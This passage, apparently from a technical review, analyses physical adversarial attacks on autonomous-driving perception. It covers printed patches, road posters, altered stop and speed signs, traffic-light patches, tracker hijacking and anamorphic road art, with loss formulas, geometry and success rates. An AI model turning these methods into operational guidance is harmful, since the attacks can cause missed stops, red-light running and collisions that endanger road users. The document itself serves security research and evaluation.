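Braunegg and colleagues also tested whether software could find the patches. They first fine-tuned a detector on COCO images with patches pasted in. On the photographs, it found 98.1% of the patches and reached an average precision of 94.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But a version trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6%. Both detectors had probably learned to find colourful, highly textured shapes, and most of the high-scoring false alarms were such shapes. An attacker could probably evade them by giving the patch more natural colours.

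Two other baselines needed no examples of patches for their basic scores. One examined 4,428 detections that a Faster R-CNN model made on the test photographs, including 273 fooling events. It scored each detection by how unusual its features were for its class, or by how much the class prediction varied when half the units in a late layer were randomly switched off. Both scores helped to separate false detections from the rest. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that the second score worked because many fooling events had an unintended label and lay close to the boundary between classes. If so, a patch that confidently produces its target class would be harder to flag. The other baseline used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilt parts of patches poorly, but it also rebuilt foliage poorly.

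### False vehicles on the road surface

More recent attacks target 3D detectors, which estimate each object's position around the car in metres, not only its place in the image. Many of these detectors use cameras alone and convert the images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of the surroundings seen from above, where they draw their boxes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack Against Vision-Based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, made camera-based bird's-eye-view detectors report a vehicle where a poster lay flat on the road. To optimise the poster, their program computes how it would look from the car. For each image pixel that the poster would cover, it uses the camera's position and lens data and the height of the road to find the matching point on the poster. This calculation is differentiable, so gradients can flow from the detector's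 output back to the poster. During optimisation, the program covers up the real objects in each scene and uses a ground truth that contains only the false vehicle, much as *DPatch* does.

The resulting poster looks like meaningless graffiti. A second attack from the same group, AdvRoad, disguises the poster as road surface. Wang, He and colleagues presented it in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* at the AAAI conference in 2026. They cropped more than 2,000 pictures of road from drone photographs and used them to train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into an image. They trained it to produce images that a second network, which distinguishes real road from generated road, classifies as real, and that make the 3D detector report a vehicle. A further stage adjusts the random numbers to find the poster that works best in a particular scene.

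AdvRoad was tested on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six camera views per frame. The poster measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car, at two positions in each of 1,000 frames. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1. Three detector designs were each tested with two backbones, giving six detectors. The attacks were white-box, meaning that each poster was made with access to the internals of the detector it was tested on. The table also includes three controls.

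| Detector and backbone | No poster | Random poster | Photo of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

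The most informative control is a flat photograph of a car, which did almost as well as the optimised poster on BEVDet4D with ResNet50. Much of the poster's success on that detector therefore requires no adversarial pattern. On BEVFormer with the same backbone, the photograph accounts for very little of the poster's success. AdvRoad's advantage over a photograph is partly that drivers are less likely to notice it.

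The AdvRoad column also assumes a poster adapted to the scene. With posters used straight from the generator, the rate on BEVDet with ResNet50 was 23.4%, below that of the vehicle photograph. An attacker who prints one poster for many roads would probably get a rate closer to this. The earlier graffiti-like poster works across scenes without adaptation and is much stronger, reaching 91% on BEVDet and 82.6% on BEVFormer. After two further rounds of training on images with the posters, though, the detectors reported a false vehicle in fewer than 2% of attacks with the graffiti poster, compared with about 20% with AdvRoad.

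Many of the false vehicles also appeared slightly away from the poster's centre. AdvRoad's rates fell to between 8% and 29% when only detections within half a metre of the centre counted. On the KITTI dataset, the attack on BEVDet worked best at 9 to 10 metres. At shorter distances, part of the poster may be outside the camera's view, and at longer distances the poster covers too few pixels.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues had to train their own detector, because the conversion to a bird's-eye view depends on the camera. They built a platform with a front camera and a laser scanner, and used the scanner only to label the training data. They printed a poster on cheap banner fabric.

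| Condition | False vehicle reported |
|---|---|
| Sunlit ground | 170 of 344 (49.4%) |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 (43.8%) |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 (40.2%) |
| Shaded ground | 78 of 276 (28.3%) |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 (19.5%) |

These results show that the attack still works when the poster is printed, folded or partly covered, provided the attackers have the detector's weights. They do not measure how well a poster transfers to an unknown detector. The dependence on the camera suggests that transfer would be difficult, since a poster made for one car may have to work with a different lens, mounting height and network in another.

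### Why patches lose strength between screen and print

The drop from 50% to 17% for Faster R-CNN in the APRICOT photographs looks like a loss due to printing, but the photographed patches were also much smaller in the picture. Braunegg and colleagues give separate rates for patches that fill less than 10%, 10% to 20%, and more than 20% of the image. Of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 belong to the smallest group, compared with 100 of the 300 digital tests. In the digital tests, the patches produced the intended class at rates of 7%, 64% and 83% in the three groups. If the digital patches had had the same mix of sizes as the photographs, their overall rate would have been

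( 333 × 7% + 9 × 64% + 2 × 83% ) / 344 ≈ 9%

This is lower than the 17% in the photographs. The middle column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for the other detectors, and for false detections of any class.

| Detector and outcome | Digital test | Digital test, with the photographs' sizes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, intended class | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD, intended class | 23% | 6% | 6% |
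| RetinaNet, intended class | 39% | 8% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN, any class | 89% | 80% | 43% |
| SSD, any class | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| RetinaNet, any class | 78% | 62% | 29% |

For the intended class, patch size accounts for most or all of the loss. For detections of any class, a gap of 33 to 37 percentage points remains, which may be due to printing, lighting and viewing angle. Size could still explain some of this gap, because the smallest digital patches filled at least 5% of the image, while a typical photographed patch filled only 2%.

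Small patches can work if the attacker optimises them for that size. Zhao and colleagues' poster would fill 2% of a frame only if the frame covered 18 square metres of the scene. An ordinary phone camera covers many times that area at 25 metres, yet the detector still reported a stop sign in over 80% of frames at that distance on the cloudy day. Zhao and colleagues designed the poster to target the detector's grid for small objects, whereas the APRICOT patches had to work at scales of up to 50% of the image. The APRICOT patches also had only 500 optimisation steps, compared with 50,000 in Zhao and colleagues' basic procedure. The target class may matter too, since Zhao and colleagues suspect that some detectors are especially sensitive to stop signs.

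Colour changes also make patches less effective. Printers reproduce pale colours more accurately than vivid ones, so Zhao and colleagues proposed limiting the saturation of every pixel. The camera and the light then alter the colours again. AdvRoad's optimisation included random changes in brightness and contrast, but its rate was still 21 points lower on shaded ground than in sunlight. Glare also weakened the false stop sign at long range.

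Viewing angle had a smaller effect at the angles found in most photographs. The optimisation for APRICOT rotated the patches but never tilted them away from the camera. On Faster R-CNN, its patches produced the intended class in 21% of head-on photographs and 16% of those at an angle of up to 45 degrees. None of the nine photographs at steeper angles produced the intended class, although most still led to some false detection.

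The APRICOT rates are averages over photographs that volunteers took from arbitrary positions. A car's camera records a patch at every size from a few pixels upwards as the car drives towards it, so a patch that fails in most of the photographs could still produce a false object in many consecutive frames during the last few metres, when it fills enough of the picture.

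## Printed patches that make a real object read as something else

A printed pattern that relabels a real stop sign has to work on every candidate box on the sign, at every distance and angle from which the camera sees it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) gave early examples in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, where stickers on a stop sign made YOLOv2 miss the sign or mislabel it. They published pictures and a video but no success rates. In the video, YOLOv2 recognised the sign only when the camera was close.

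### ShapeShifter: a stop sign that reads as a person

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, describe theirs as the first reproducible attack that gives a printed object a label of the attacker's choice on Faster R-CNN. They had the weights of a detector trained on COCO, and they minimised

E [ (1/m) · Σᵢ L( F(rᵢ), y′ ) ] + c · ‖ x′ − x₀ ‖²

Here x′ is the altered sign, x₀ an ordinary stop sign and y′ the target label. The detector's first stage proposes regions r₁ to r_m, and its second stage gives each region rᵢ the class probabilities F(rᵢ). E is the expectation over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. Chen and colleagues average the loss L over all proposals, much as Dense Adversary Generation sums over them. The last term keeps the sign recognisable, and a smaller c allows a stronger pattern.

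The proposals cause a difficulty. The step that prunes overlapping ones has no useful gradient, since a tiny change to a pixel either leaves the same proposals in place or abruptly removes one. Chen and colleagues therefore split each optimisation step in two:

1. Paste the sign into a random scene, run the first stage and keep the proposals that survive pruning.
2. Treat the coordinates of these proposals as constants, compute the average class loss, and change the sign's pixels along its gradient.

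The next step begins with new proposals, so the attack also reaches regions that the detector proposes only after the sign has changed.

Chen and colleagues altered only the red part of the sign. When they altered the whole sign, a pattern strong enough to survive printing made it hard for people to recognise. People notice colour changes more on light surfaces, so leaving the white letters unchanged let them change the red more strongly. The result is a complete replacement sign, not a small sticker.

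They made one sign to read as a person, one to read as a sports ball and one to read as anything but a stop sign. Indoors, they photographed each from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of 0 to 60 degrees. They then filmed the signs beside an ordinary stop sign from a car approaching at 5 to 15 miles per hour from about 200 feet (61 metres) away. The table shows what the detector reported for the stronger version of each pattern, excluding boxes with confidence below 30%.

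| Target and test | Intended label | Another wrong label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 15 indoor photographs | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person, 405 frames from the car | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball, 15 indoor photographs | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports ball, 445 frames from the car | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any wrong label, 15 indoor photographs | – | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Any wrong label, 367 frames from the car | – | 6 | 361 | 0 |

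The "person" sign succeeded in 87% of the indoor photographs but only 47% of the frames from the car. Distance alone does not explain the drop, because the detector found the ordinary stop sign in every frame. In most frames of all three videos, the detector missed the patterned sign rather than giving it a wrong label. It labelled the sign with no chosen label a clock in nine indoor photographs, usually with 99% confidence, but did not detect it in 98% of the frames from the car.

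All three signs failed at 60 degrees, an angle the optimisation had not simulated. Weaker, less conspicuous versions did much worse indoors, with success rates of 13% for "person" and 27% for "sports ball".

In the "sports ball" result, the pattern in effect hides the sign and adds a phantom ball, rather than simply relabelling the sign. Chen and colleagues remark that the pattern looks like a ball painted in the upper right corner of the sign, and the detector's box lies on that corner. The result still counts as relabelling because the count does not depend on where the box is.

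### One set of photographs, four success rates

The indoor results for the "person" sign give very different success rates depending on how one counts.

| What counts as success | Photographs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" is not the highest-scoring label | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| "Person" is the highest-scoring label | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| "Person" is the highest-scoring label and there is no stop sign beside it | 11 of 15 | 73% |
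| "Person" is the highest-scoring label, at a confidence threshold of 50% | 9 of 15 | 60% |

Chen and colleagues use the first two rules, which allow a correct label to appear beside the wrong one. The third figure applies the rule from their transfer test, which counts any detected stop sign as a failure. By that rule, the attack failed in three of the 15 photographs, because the targeted detector still found a stop sign. One of the three was taken at 60 degrees. In the other two, "person" had a higher score than "stop sign", but a car that brakes for any reported stop sign would still have stopped.

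The researchers lowered the threshold from the software's default of 50% to 30% to make their own test stricter. A lower threshold makes it harder to hide a sign, but it can make relabelling easier because low-scoring wrong labels also count. Four of the 13 "person" boxes scored between 41% and 49% and would have disappeared at the default threshold.

The transfer test covered seven other detectors. Three detected a stop sign in at most four photographs of the "person" sign, and the other four did so in 11 to 15. These counts show how often the detectors missed the stop sign, but not whether they labeled it "person" instead.

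### People and cars in printed camouflage

Flat signs are easier to attack than clothes, which stretch and fold. *ShapeShifter* attacks only the class scores, whereas *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* combines three losses to make people read as a "dog" or "bird":

L_rpn + λ₁ · L_class + λ₂ · L_box

The first term lowers the objectness of the proposals and distorts their boxes. The second lowers the probability of "person" and raises the target class's, and the third distorts the final boxes. For the first 100 steps, the program uses only L_rpn and a term for smooth colours. It also randomly stretches and warps the pattern to imitate cloth, and keeps it close to a natural picture so that it can pass as a print on clothing.

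The losses partly conflict. The detector can report a dog only if some proposal survives the first stage, but L_rpn pushes proposals towards "background". The combination therefore suits an attacker who wants to remove the label "person" and doesn't care whether the detector reports a dog instead.

The paper's measure has the same bias. It is the share of images in which the detector still reports the correct class, so a missed person and a person labelled "dog" count equally as failures. It also ignores the box's position. On 1,080 rendered images of a standing figure with patterns on eight areas of clothing, the share fell from 98% to 7% for Faster R-CNN with VGG16. Natural pictures in the same places left it at 96%. Without the losses on proposals and boxes, the share was 18%, and without the simulated stretching of the cloth, it was 66%, so simulating the stretching contributed more than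 those losses did.

The researchers then put the printed patterns on volunteers, who walked towards a camera while changing posture. The detector reported a person in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%). The published frames show people labelled "dog", but the paper does not give the number of frames with that label. Distance, steep angles, dim light and motion blur made the patterns less effective.

In a test on a parked Volvo and a parked Volkswagen, the printed patterns covered the bodywork but not the windows, lights or tyres. The detector reported a car in 24% of 120 photographs and 26% of 453 video frames. Some of the pictures show a car labelled "bird", although this version of the attack had no target class.

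### Speed limit signs: relabelling and phantoms in the same test

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) offer the most direct comparison of relabelling with phantom objects. They trained YOLOv5 on 50 classes of Chinese traffic signs and printed four kinds of adversarial sign to the usual specifications for size and material. Three were altered 40 km/h signs, meant to go undetected, to get any wrong label, or to be read as a 60 km/h limit. The fourth, the phantom, started from a blank image and was meant to be read as a 5 km/h limit.

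The losses differ in what they keep and what they remove. Let P be the objectness of a candidate box and V(c) its probability for class c. For one box, leaving out a constant factor, they are

phantom sign:  1 / ( P · V(5) )

any wrong label:  1 / P + 1 / ( 1 − V(40) )

chosen wrong label:  1 / P + 1 / V(60) + Σ 1 / ( 1 − V(z) ), summed over all classes z except 60

The printed formula leaves the correct class out of the sum instead of the target class, which is probably a mistake because it would penalise the label the attacker wants. The two relabelling losses also include a term that keeps the sign looking close to normal.

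For the main test, Jia and colleagues drove towards the signs at 20 to 30 km/h in sunshine, from up to 30 metres away. In a separate test, they ran four other detectors on footage of the same signs filmed from straight ahead. The table gives the success rates.

| Goal | YOLOv5, from the car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
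| Any wrong label | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Chosen wrong label | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Phantom sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

On YOLOv5, both kinds of relabelling beat the phantom by at least 30 points. On detectors that the attack had not used, the chosen label's advantage over the phantom shrinks or reverses. Jia and colleagues explain that the pattern only has to erase features to hide a sign or spoil its label. To create a phantom or a chosen label, it has to imitate the features of a particular class, which are harder to transfer to another network.

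Part of the gap on YOLOv5 may come from which frames each rate covers. The phantom rate covers every frame, while the relabelling rate covers only frames in which the detector reads an unaltered sign correctly. For example, if the detector can read an ordinary sign in 75 of a video's 100 frames and the attack produces the wrong label in 69 of those 75, the relabelling rate is 92%, but over all frames it would be 69%. The restriction is reasonable, since an attack can't relabel a sign that the detector would have missed anyway, but it means the two rates are not directly comparable. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a 40 sign already has the shape and red ring of a 60 sign.

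When Jia and colleagues raised the "60" sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, its success rate rose from 3% to 57% at distances of 25 to 30 metres but fell by 45 percentage points within 10 metres. At night, the lower sign almost always failed within 10 metres.

In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) found no such gap between the two goals. They drew patterns on signs in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp lights it up. In low light, phantoms and wrong labels both succeeded at least 98.31% of the time, compared with at least 87.81% for hiding. But their wrong labels are errors by the classifier that names a sign after a detector has located it, which is an easier target than a detector's full output.

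### Signs tested only on classifiers

Much of the research on altered signs tests classifiers rather than detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many attacks on sign recognition but only a few on sign detection. A classifier must give the sign some label, so an attack on it cannot make the sign vanish.

Zhu and colleagues printed their sound-triggered patch to test hiding and creating objects, but they tested wrong labels only on classifiers in simulation. The average success rate in those simulations was 85.7%, but it varied greatly by target class. On one classifier, it was above 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus".

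*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) finds where to place plain black or white stickers so that they change the label of street signs, but it adds the stickers digitally to Street View pictures. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) simulates an infrared display on a 30 km/h sign, and frequent wrong labels include limits of 50, 70 and 80 km/h.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a printed attack on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. The researchers covered about 19% of the sign with two paper bars, optimised on other models, and took four photographs from 0.8 to 4.6 metres away. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four with the paper's defence did so in 12 of 16. Sixteen cases from four photographs are too few for a reliable rate, and 4.6 metres is very close for a moving car.

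### Red lights that read as green

After their digital tests, Pavlitska and colleagues printed their patch and put it under real traffic lights. The first was a mobile construction-site light, which they photographed from 2 to 10 metres away. They then ran YOLOv7 on the pictures. Patches of 60 and 75 centimetres performed about equally well, but a 45-centimetre patch stopped suppressing detection of the red light as the distance grew.

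Adding a loss meant to keep the box on the traffic light worked on screen, but in print the patch made the detector miss the red light without reporting a green one. Pavlitska and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture contributed most to the label "green". Only the patch made without this loss had a region along its top edge that contributed strongly. In some of the apparent flips, the detector may therefore be missing the red light and reporting a false green one on the patch just below it, much like the ball on the stop sign.

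The final test used an automated Audi Q5 on a closed site, with YOLOv8 as the detector. The car's software combines the detector's output over time and compares it with a stored map of the traffic lights. It accepts boxes that lie slightly off the mapped position, but it discards false lights elsewhere and treats a missing light as "unknown". A patch can change the car's behaviour only if the detector keeps reporting the wrong colour over many frames.

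A patch under one traffic light had no effect when several lights applied to the car. Under a clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the detector's confidence that the light was red. Under cloud, it sometimes changed the label from red to green, and the largest patch, 80 centimetres wide, worked best. Pavlitska and colleagues judged the results by eye and give no success rate. They also define the reverse attack, which makes a green light read as red, but report results with printed patches only for red lights.

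When the attack worked, the car approached the red light without slowing down. Closer than 7 metres, the software's output sometimes switched rapidly between red and green, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. Within 2 metres the software always identified the correct colour, but by then the car could no longer stop before the line and came to rest in the intersection.

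## Simulated driving and tracking after a false, wrong or shifted box

The tracker in a driving system combines detections over time, as the Audi's traffic light software does, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame may not affect the car. But if the patch shifts a box at the right moment, the effect can continue after the patch is gone.

### From boxes to tracks

A tracker keeps a list of tracks, each with the estimated position and velocity of one object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design. (They are not the group that printed the speed limit signs.) For every new frame, the tracker goes through four steps:

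1. Predict where each tracked object should now be, based on its last position and velocity.
2. Match the detector's boxes to these predictions, usually by IoU.
3. Correct the position and velocity of each track that has a match.
4. Start a provisional track for each box without a match, and delete tracks that have gone without one for too long.

The hit count H is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker confirms it. The reserved age R is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. Real systems often use smaller values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give values for two open-source driving systems,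 Baidu Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) and Autoware (H = 3, R = 5).

Confirmed tracks go to a prediction step, which estimates where each object will move, and then to planning, which chooses the car's path and speed. A higher H keeps out more phantoms but delays the system's response to real objects. A higher R keeps the tracks of real objects through brief misses, but it also keeps the track of a confirmed phantom after the patch stops working.

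Suppose that H is 3 and that frames are independent. The chance that a phantom appears in three given frames is then

0.17³ ≈ 0.5%  or  0.79³ ≈ 49%

for per-frame success rates of 0.17 and 0.79. The lower rate is that of the Faster R-CNN patches in the APRICOT photographs, and the higher one comes from the best of Eykholt and colleagues' videos of false stop signs. A camera gives the patch many chances, however. Over 60 frames, or two seconds of video, the chance of at least one run of three is about 21% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one.

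Outcomes in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the patch appears at nearly the same size and angle and in the same light. Successes and failures therefore come in runs. The tracker will confirm a phantom that appears in 17 consecutive frames out of 100, but never one that appears in every sixth frame, although the success rate is about the same.

### Tracker hijacking

To remove an object from a tracker with R = 60, a patch would have to hide it for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that the patch needs a success rate of over 98%, since hiding the object in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. If frames are independent, even 98.3% is too low, because the patch would hide the object in all 60 frames only 36% of the time. Apollo uses an R of 6, so a patch would have to hide the object for only 6 frames in a row.

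Jia and colleagues therefore looked for a way to divert an existing track, an attack they call tracker hijacking. A patch on the back of a vehicle makes the detector drop the vehicle's real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position enough that the tracker matches it to the existing track and registers the shift as movement.

The correction step explains why this works. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which in one dimension has the form

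x = x⁻ + k · (z − x⁻)  and  v = v⁻ + g · (z − x⁻)

where x⁻ and v⁻ are the predicted position and velocity, z is the position of the detected box, and x and v are the corrected values. The gains k and g, here between 0 and 1, depend on how noisy the filter assumes the detector to be.

Take a car that stays in the same place in the image, with a box 100 pixels wide. Let k be 0.5 and g 0.2, and let the tracker accept a match at an IoU of 0.3 or more.

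| Frame | False box, relative to the prediction | Corrected position | Velocity | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 pixels to the left | 25 pixels off | 10 pixels per frame | 35 pixels off |
| 2 | 50 pixels to the left | 60 pixels off | 20 pixels per frame | 80 pixels off |

Each false box matches the track because its IoU with the prediction is 50/150, or 0.33. If the real box returns in the third frame, its IoU with the prediction is 20/180, or 0.11, so it no longer matches. The old track keeps moving at 20 pixels per frame until it has gone R frames without a match. The tracker treats the real car as a new object and doesn't confirm it until it reaches H hits. With the recommended settings, the false movement lasts up to 2 seconds and the real car is missing for 0.2 seconds.

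In a move-in attack, the attacker makes a parked car seem to pull into the lane, which may cause an emergency stop. In a move-out attack, the attacker makes a car ahead seem to leave the lane, and the vehicle behind may drive into it.

Jia and colleagues tested both attacks with digital patches on 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) dataset, using YOLOv3 as the detector. The attack needed two to three frames on average. Fooling the detector in three consecutive frames hijacked the track almost every time, while hiding the object succeeded in at most about 25% of cases unless it lasted R frames. Move-in attacks generally took fewer frames because a parked car already appears to move away from the lane as the camera passes, so the false velocity differs more from the true one.

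These rates assume that the patch fools the detector in the chosen frames, which proved difficult. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-ran the method with Apollo's tracker, and the method succeeded in only 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. The loss that erases the real box and the loss that creates the false one interfered with each other. Depending on their relative weight, the real box disappeared without a replacement, stayed where it was or turned into several boxes.

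### From a digital hijack to a printed one

ControlLoc optimises one loss at a time:

L = L_score, if the real box survives NMS or the false one does not

L = L_position, otherwise

L_score lowers the real box's confidence and raises the false one's. Once the detector reports only the false box, L_position moves it towards a target position, as far to the side as it can go while still overlapping the real box enough for a typical tracker to match the two. So the attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's details.

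The program also searches for the best place for the patch on the rear of the vehicle. In a comparison that used 1,000 optimisation steps per patch, this search raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. Across four detectors, four trackers and two driving datasets, digital attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time and took an average of 2.8 frames. The patch covered about 12% of the target vehicle's area in the image.

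For the physical test, Ma and colleagues put a printed patch of 74 by 74 centimetres on the back of a sedan and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the videos. They made one patch for each direction of movement. Hijacking succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos, with rates of 85% on a sunlit rooftop and 70% inside a parking structure. Move-in attacks succeeded in 80% of trials and move-out attacks in 75%. Without the patch, the tracker never lost the car.

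This is much better evidence for box shifting than a fall in mAP, because success depends on where the false box is. But it is limited to one car model, clear weather and an attacker who has the detector's weights.

### What happens when the car can react

In a closed-loop test, the car responds to what its software detects, and its response changes the next camera images. Some driving simulator tests aren't closed-loop. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) places patches on trucks in the simulator CARLA and runs a detector on images from several viewpoints. This tests the detector under realistic perspectives but doesn't show whether a car would brake.

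Ma and colleagues took an intermediate route. They ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator and fed it track positions modelled on their physical videos instead of simulated camera images. Over 160 runs at 20 and 40 km/h, move-in attacks caused needless emergency stops 91.3% of the time, and move-out attacks caused collisions 71.3% of the time. (The paper's text gives 65% for move-out attacks at 40 km/h, but in its table that is the average for 20 km/h. At 40 km/h it was 77.5%.)

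If each of these runs began with a successful hijack, as the set-up suggests, the chance that a printed patch leads to a collision is lower. Combining the physical and simulated rates for move-out attacks gives

0.75 × 0.713 ≈ 53%

### High scores without a missed stop

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack's per-frame success predicts driving errors. They used attacks that hide stop signs, including those by Eykholt, Zhao and the group behind the speed limit signs, and filmed the printed signs at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance bands, and reproduced these rates in a simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a simulated car.

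The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but the car never missed a stop at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The sign always had a confirmed track before the car had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car had to brake about 15 metres from the sign, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames.

The 71.2% average is a poor measure of the patch's effect. It covers nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 could not detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The attack therefore scored about 100% in five bands where YOLOv2 would have missed the sign without the patch. The average over the other four is 35%, and between 10 and 15 metres YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one (76.2% compared with 71.3%).

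Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

s = f · L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car drives at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². A width of 30 pixels occurs about 11 times as often as one of 100 pixels. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally during optimisation. The new version, SysAdv, follows the 1/s² distribution and leaves out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

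| Original attack and detector | Frames with the sign hidden, before and after | Missed stops with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Speed limit sign group, YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| Speed limit sign group, YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Each missed-stop rate comes from ten runs. In most settings, an increase of 17 to 21 percentage points in per-frame success raised missed stops from none to a majority of runs, because most of the gain came at the distances that mattered for braking.

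The original attacks did sometimes cause missed stops and collisions. At 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, one of them caused missed stops in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. It caused none with hard braking. In a separate test with adversarial T-shirts, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

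The simulation also treats frames as independent within each distance band. At a success rate of 60%, it deletes each detection with a probability of 60%, regardless of what happened in the previous frame. A real patch would probably cause longer runs of misses, so the simulated rate of missed stops, which was zero, may be too low.

Getting a tracker to confirm a phantom object is easier than getting it to drop a real one, because the phantom has to appear in only H frames, while the real object has to stay undetected for R frames. In Autoware, H is 3 and R is 5; under the recommended settings, H is 6 and R is 60. Zhao and colleagues' poster produced a false stop sign in at least 63% of frames from a moving car. If frames were independent, that rate would give a run of three within one second about 99% of the time. However, the phantom also has to last long enough to affect the car's speed.

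### False stop signs on clothing

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that phantoms failed when they did not last. They optimised a stop-sign pattern on YOLOv5, disguised it as a red camellia and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians in CARLA. On YOLOv5, the pattern succeeded in 32.57% of test images, compared with 0.66% for a plain picture of the flower.

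The car used SimLingo, a driving agent that interprets camera images with a language model. It was the only one of 27 available agents that reacted properly to stop signs. The researchers removed the real stop sign from an intersection and counted a success only if the car stopped completely while the agent reported a stop sign.

| Print on the shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking beside the car |
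|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Plain camellia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Adversarial camellia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With two pedestrians, each shirt carried half of the pattern, so the visible pattern was larger. Size mattered, since the car also stopped when the researchers put the pattern on a stop-sign pole or enlarged a single pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real sign.

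With the adversarial print, the car stopped for two walking pedestrians but not for two standing ones, even though the agent reported more stop signs per run for the standing pair (25.8) than for the walking pair (22.3). The number of detections alone therefore does not explain the results. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think the moving pattern stayed in view and slowed the car before it reached the intersection.

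The evidence that the adversarial pattern caused the stops is weak. With ten runs per condition, chance could easily produce the difference between five stops and three, and even between five and one (two-sided p ≈ 0.14 in Fisher's exact test). The agent's ratio of reported stop signs to reported pedestrians was also higher for the plain flower than for the adversarial one. The test is better evidence that a detection has to persist than that this patch works.

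### Road art that looks like a car

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, created false vehicles with anamorphic art, a distorted picture on the road that looks three-dimensional from one position. The geometry comes from drawing a line from the camera over the top of the imagined object to the road. For a camera at height c and an object of height h at distance d, the picture's length and the width of its far edge are

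length = d · h / (c − h)  and  far width = w · c / (c − h)

where w is the object's width. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a false object 1 metre high and 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 8 metres needs a picture 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, wider than a normal lane. As the object's height approaches that of the camera, the picture becomes infinitely long.

The researchers chose the picture using YOLOv2 and tested it in CARLA on four other detectors. Its success rate was over 90% in the best conditions. It began to work within 6 to 10 metres, depending on the conditions, and at speeds of 20 to 50 miles per hour it fooled the detector in all frames before the car was 7 metres away. Rain and darkness reduced its effect, and RetinaNet was much less susceptible than Faster R-CNN.

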